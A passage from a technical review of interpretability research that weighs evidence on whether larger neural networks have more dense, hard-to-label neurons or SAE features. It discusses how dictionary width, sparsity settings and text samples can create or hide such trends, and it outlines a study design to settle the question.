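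*Sparse Transformer* (2026) varies layer width within one design and reports detection scores for 100 random neurons in each language model. Ordinary models at 1, 4 and 32 times a base width scored 0.565, 0.605 and 0.667. A model of the largest width that keeps only the strongest neurons on each token scored 0.866. Widening the ordinary model 32-fold raised the score by about 0.10, perhaps because fewer concepts had to share each neuron, and enforcing sparsity at that width raised it by about 0.20 more.

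The first step, from 0.565 to 0.605, could be chance, since the 95% interval for the narrowest model runs from 0.51 to 0.61. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from top-activating text, and the test sampled ten activating examples for each neuron in proportion to activation strength, so a passage with an activation of 10 was ten times as likely to be chosen as one with an activation of 1. If the wider models' neurons had more unrelated weak activity, this test would mostly miss it.

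### Hundreds of vision models

The human study of nine vision models by Zimmermann and colleagues found no benefit from scale, but it covered only 767 units. In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. This let them score more than 70 million units in 835 models.

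Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating test images, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the two sets of reference images. With $s(q,E)$ as the average similarity of an image to a set, the estimated chance of a correct answer is

$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-)-s(q^-,E^+)+s(q^-,E^-)\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, and the researchers fitted $\alpha$ to a small part of the human data. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test images. These scores correlated with the human scores at 0.98 for whole models and 0.80 for single units, about as high as the noise in the human data allows. But a unit can also score well by elimination, because a close match between $q^-$ and $E^-$ raises $p$ even if $q^+$ looks nothing like its reference images.

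Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified ImageNet photographs more accurately tended to have lower averages, with a correlation of about −0.5, but accuracy is not the same as size. When the researchers trained a single ResNet-50, its average rose to about 0.93 in the first of 100 passes through the data, then slowly declined as accuracy improved. The number of units stayed the same throughout, so size did not cause the decline.

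Most of the difference between models came from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in every model, but some models had a second cluster of units just above the chance level of 0.5. A larger share of bad units would fit the hypothesis, but these units failed on extreme images, where a top-example test catches them. All the test images came from the extremes of each unit's range, so the 70 million scores contain no information about weaker activations.

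Within a network, wider layers tended to score higher, which agrees with the language-model result. In a later comparison, Colin and colleagues found that four vision models trained for general use were consistently less interpretable than conventionally trained ones of the same size, which suggests that training also matters. They found no correlation between interpretability and performance on any benchmark they examined, though with only six models they could have missed a moderate one.

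### One SAE recipe across a model family

Studies that train SAEs the same way on several sizes of one model address the question more directly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as its layer had dimensions and kept the 32 largest activations on each token. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 random features from each SAE.

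Fuzzing scores rose with model size, both for trained models and for copies with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. The random copies scored clearly lower than the trained models at the smallest sizes, but by 6.9 billion parameters their scores were similar. Only a control in which every token received fresh random noise stayed near chance.

A trend that appears in untrained networks can't be due to what larger models learn. Heap and colleagues suspect it comes from the size of the dictionaries, which grew with the models from about 33,000 to 262,000 features. Each feature in a small dictionary has to account for more of the input, which makes it harder to describe. The untrained networks' features also tended to respond to one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to label.

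Delisle and Tan used a different SAE setup, with four times as many features as dimensions and 64 active features per token. Their scores by model size come closest to covering the full range of activations, because they tested every quartile. In the standard SAEs, scores for random features rose by about 0.09 across the Pythia sizes with either set of labels. The table shows scores for the SAEs trained after removing the dominant direction, to check whether massive activations explain the rise.

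| Model | Dictionary width | Average density | Score, Qwen's labels | Score, Mistral's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 3,072 | 2.1% | 0.737 | 0.704 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8,192 | 0.8% | 0.755 | 0.755 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 16,384 | 0.4% | 0.799 | 0.766 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9,216 | 0.7% | 0.806 | 0.757 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14,336 | 0.4% | 0.801 | 0.746 |

Pythia's scores still rose by 0.06 from the smallest model to the largest with either set of labels, while Gemma's hardly changed. Delisle and Tan's intervals for other differences between sets of 100 features extend about 0.05 to either side, so the Pythia rise is probably real and the Gemma differences could easily be due to chance. Those differences include the largest drop in the standard SAEs, Gemma's 0.03 on near misses.

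This appears to count against the hypothesis, which predicts that full-range scores fall. But the average density column reflects the SAE settings, not the models. An SAE that keeps $k$ activations per token from a dictionary of $m$ features has an average density of $k/m$, so keeping $k$ at 64 while widening the dictionary makes the average feature sparser regardless of the model. Delisle and Tan also don't give separate scores for top examples, so the gap between top and full-range scores could have grown while both rose.

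### Neuron density and model size

Studying neurons avoids this problem, because they are part of the model and don't depend on a dictionary. Several groups have counted active neurons in models of different sizes, mostly because skipping inactive ones saves computation. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) varied the depth and width of T5, an older language model, and found that larger versions activated a smaller share of their neurons. In many middle layers of a 32-layer version, fewer than 1% of the neurons were active on an average token, a lower share than in any of the shallower versions.

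Many newer models use activation functions that almost never give exactly zero, so a neuron's density means little without a threshold for counting it as active. In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) ignored the neurons with the smallest contributions, raising the cutoff until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had increased by 1%. They counted the remaining neurons as active.

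They trained models from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters with similar proportions and estimated the share of neurons that would be active after unlimited training. With SiLU, a common activation function in recent models, the share fell by 2.7 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. With ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, it rose by 1.7 points. For a 2.4-billion-parameter ReLU model, the share was 6.5%, close to that of the smaller ones.

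The average share of neurons active on a token equals the average neuron density, so it can stay the same while the number of dense neurons changes. For example, the average is 7% if every neuron has a density of 7%, but also if a tenth have a density of 43% and the rest 3%. Luo and colleagues therefore compared how often individual neurons were active on four kinds of text. The distributions were similar at every model size, except in some layers. This is the most direct evidence against the idea that larger models have more dense neurons, though it comes from models far smaller than the largest in use.

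The rule also excludes small activations. In the 0.8-billion-parameter ReLU model, it counted 61% fewer neurons as active than counting every activation above zero would have. A larger model could therefore have more of these small activations without affecting the result.

Training length can also create a trend with model size. As training continued, ReLU models became sparser and SiLU models denser, and small models settled sooner than large ones. After the same number of training tokens, larger ReLU models could therefore look denser than smaller ones just because they were further from their final state.

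Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested larger models, including Gemma 3 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. On each token, they kept just enough of a layer's largest values to make up a chosen share of the total magnitude and set the rest to zero. They then found the highest share of zeros at which the model kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks. Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, and the trend was roughly the same in Llama and Qwen models.

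Tolerance to zeroing is weaker evidence than a count of how often neurons are active. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models' activity used a smaller fraction of its available dimensions, which suggests more redundancy. If two neurons carry the same signal, a model may work almost as well without one of them, even if both are active on half of all tokens. Tolerance to zeroing is still hard to reconcile with the version of the hypothesis that says larger models depend more on widespread weak activity.

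### Dictionary width on a fixed model

Explanation scores can rise with the size of the SAE's dictionary even when the model stays the same. On Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues obtained a fuzzing score of 0.76 with about 131,000 features and 0.73 with about 16,000. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier found similar scores across dictionary sizes on Pythia-70M, including dictionaries with fewer features than the layer had dimensions.

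Part of the Gemma difference could come from which features were common enough to score. About 30% of the features in the wider dictionary were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens of web text, compared with about 10% in the narrower one. A test that needs 40 activating passages to write a label and another 100 to score it must leave out many of these features. If the scores are averages over the remaining features, and the omitted ones would have averaged 0.66, the full averages would be 0.730 for the wider dictionary and 0.723 for the narrower one, and the wider dictionary's advantage would almost disappear. If the omitted features are mostly narrow and easy to label, the advantage would grow.

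The share of rare features also depends on the text. When Paulo and colleagues switched to a dataset closer to the model's training data, the share of rarely active features in the wide dictionary fell from 30% to 15%, and the share that were never active fell from 15% to 1%. On the original dataset, lengthening the passages from 256 to 1,024 tokens reduced the never-active share to 5%. Although wider dictionaries have higher fuzzing scores, their features respond less reliably to newly written text.

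An effect of dictionary width can easily be mistaken for an effect of model size, as the counts of dense features show. About 0.64% of the features in a 16,384-feature dictionary on Gemma 2 2B had a density above 10%, against fewer than 0.06% in the 131,000-feature dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B. These shares differ by a factor of more than ten, but the counts are much closer, at about 105 dense features against fewer than 80. The wider dictionary may have added mostly sparse features while the number of dense ones stayed similar.

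### How a recipe can create or hide a trend

Researchers who compare models must choose what to hold constant, and each choice fixes something the hypothesis is about. The table shows four of these choices for Pythia-160M, whose layers have 768 dimensions, and Pythia-6.9B, whose layers have 4,096.

| Recipe | Widths | Average density, 160M | Average density, 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisle and Tan: 4 features per dimension, 64 active | 3,072 and 16,384 | 2.1% | 0.39% |
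| Heap and colleagues: 64 features per dimension, 32 active | 49,152 and 262,144 | 0.065% | 0.012% |
| Hypothetical: same width, 64 active | 16,384 for both | 0.39% | 0.39% |
| Hypothetical: 4 features per dimension, active features in proportion | 3,072 and 16,384 | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The first two recipes reduce average density by more than a factor of five, which could hide a real increase in broad features. If both models get the same width, average density can't change, but the larger model may represent more concepts than the smaller one. Each feature would then have to cover more concepts, so the recipe itself could create the trend the researchers were looking for. The last recipe allows the larger model 341 active features per token, which would make its activity look less sparse even if the model itself were no different.

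The same recipe also produces better SAEs for some model sizes than for others. When Delisle and Tan replaced the models' activity with the reconstructions from their standard SAEs, the loss rose by 0.16 in Pythia-160M, 0.11 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.24 in Pythia-6.9B. The largest model's SAE missed more of what the model does, so its labels could score well on an easier part of the model's activity.

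If the larger model's features are sparser, that alone could shrink the gap between top and full-range scores when the text sample is fixed. In 500,000 tokens, a feature's ten strongest activations are its top 0.1% if its density is 2.1%, but its top 0.5% if its density is 0.39%. The sparser feature's top examples are therefore less extreme and probably more like the rest of its distribution.

Selection can work in the other direction. To get about 250 active features for each experiment, van der Ben and colleagues drew 300 candidates from the Pythia-160M dictionary but 2,000 from the Apertus-8B one, whose features were active less often. The features they could score on the larger model were a small, unusually active minority. Scores also varied with the text. On Pythia-160M, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four datasets, and average detection scores from 0.66 to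 0.69. Comparing two models from separate papers could therefore show a 0.07 drop in simulation scores, as large as the one in the first example, only because the papers used different text.

### A study that could settle it

A decisive study would need models of several sizes from one family, all trained on the same data. Pythia is a good candidate because its developers also released the untrained starting weights. If a trend with model size also appeared in the untrained models, that would suggest it comes from the method of analysis rather than from what the models learned.

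No single way of training dictionaries is neutral, so the researchers would train a grid of them on each model at matching relative depths, varying the width and the number of active features. They could compare models at equal width, at equal width per dimension, and at an equal increase in loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activity. A trend that held in all three comparisons would be hard to attribute to the choice of dictionary. Neurons from the same layers would provide a comparison that doesn't depend on a dictionary.

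A study comparing models of different sizes would use one explainer to write every label from top examples and one scorer to test the labels on passages from each activation decile, with the same text for every model. It would have to oversample dense features, because a random hundred features would usually include none. The tests would need both random text where the feature is inactive and near misses, as well as token-level tests for features that are rarely inactive throughout a passage. The study should report how many features were too rare to score, and repeat the scoring with new draws of examples.

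The main result would be the gap between the top-decile score and the average over all deciles, in several bands of density. If band $b$ holds a share $s_b$ of the features and has an average gap $g_b$, the change in the overall gap between a small and a large model is

$$\Delta G=\sum_b \bar g_b\,\Delta s_b+\sum_b \bar s_b\,\Delta g_b$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the models and a bar is the average of the two. The first sum is the part due to a larger share of dense features, which is what the hypothesis claims. The second is the part due to labels fitting worse at the same density. In the opening example the whole change of 0.07 comes from the first sum. Repeating the calculation with each feature weighted by its density would show how much the change matters to someone reading the features active on a typical token.

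Such a study wouldn't have to be very large to detect a change of that size. The spread of fuzzing scores in Paulo and colleagues' test implies a standard deviation of about 0.13 if the scores roughly follow a bell curve. With 100 random features per model, the difference between two models' average scores would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.07 would be easy to detect. An 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.02 would require about 700 features per model, and separate estimates for each density band would require more.
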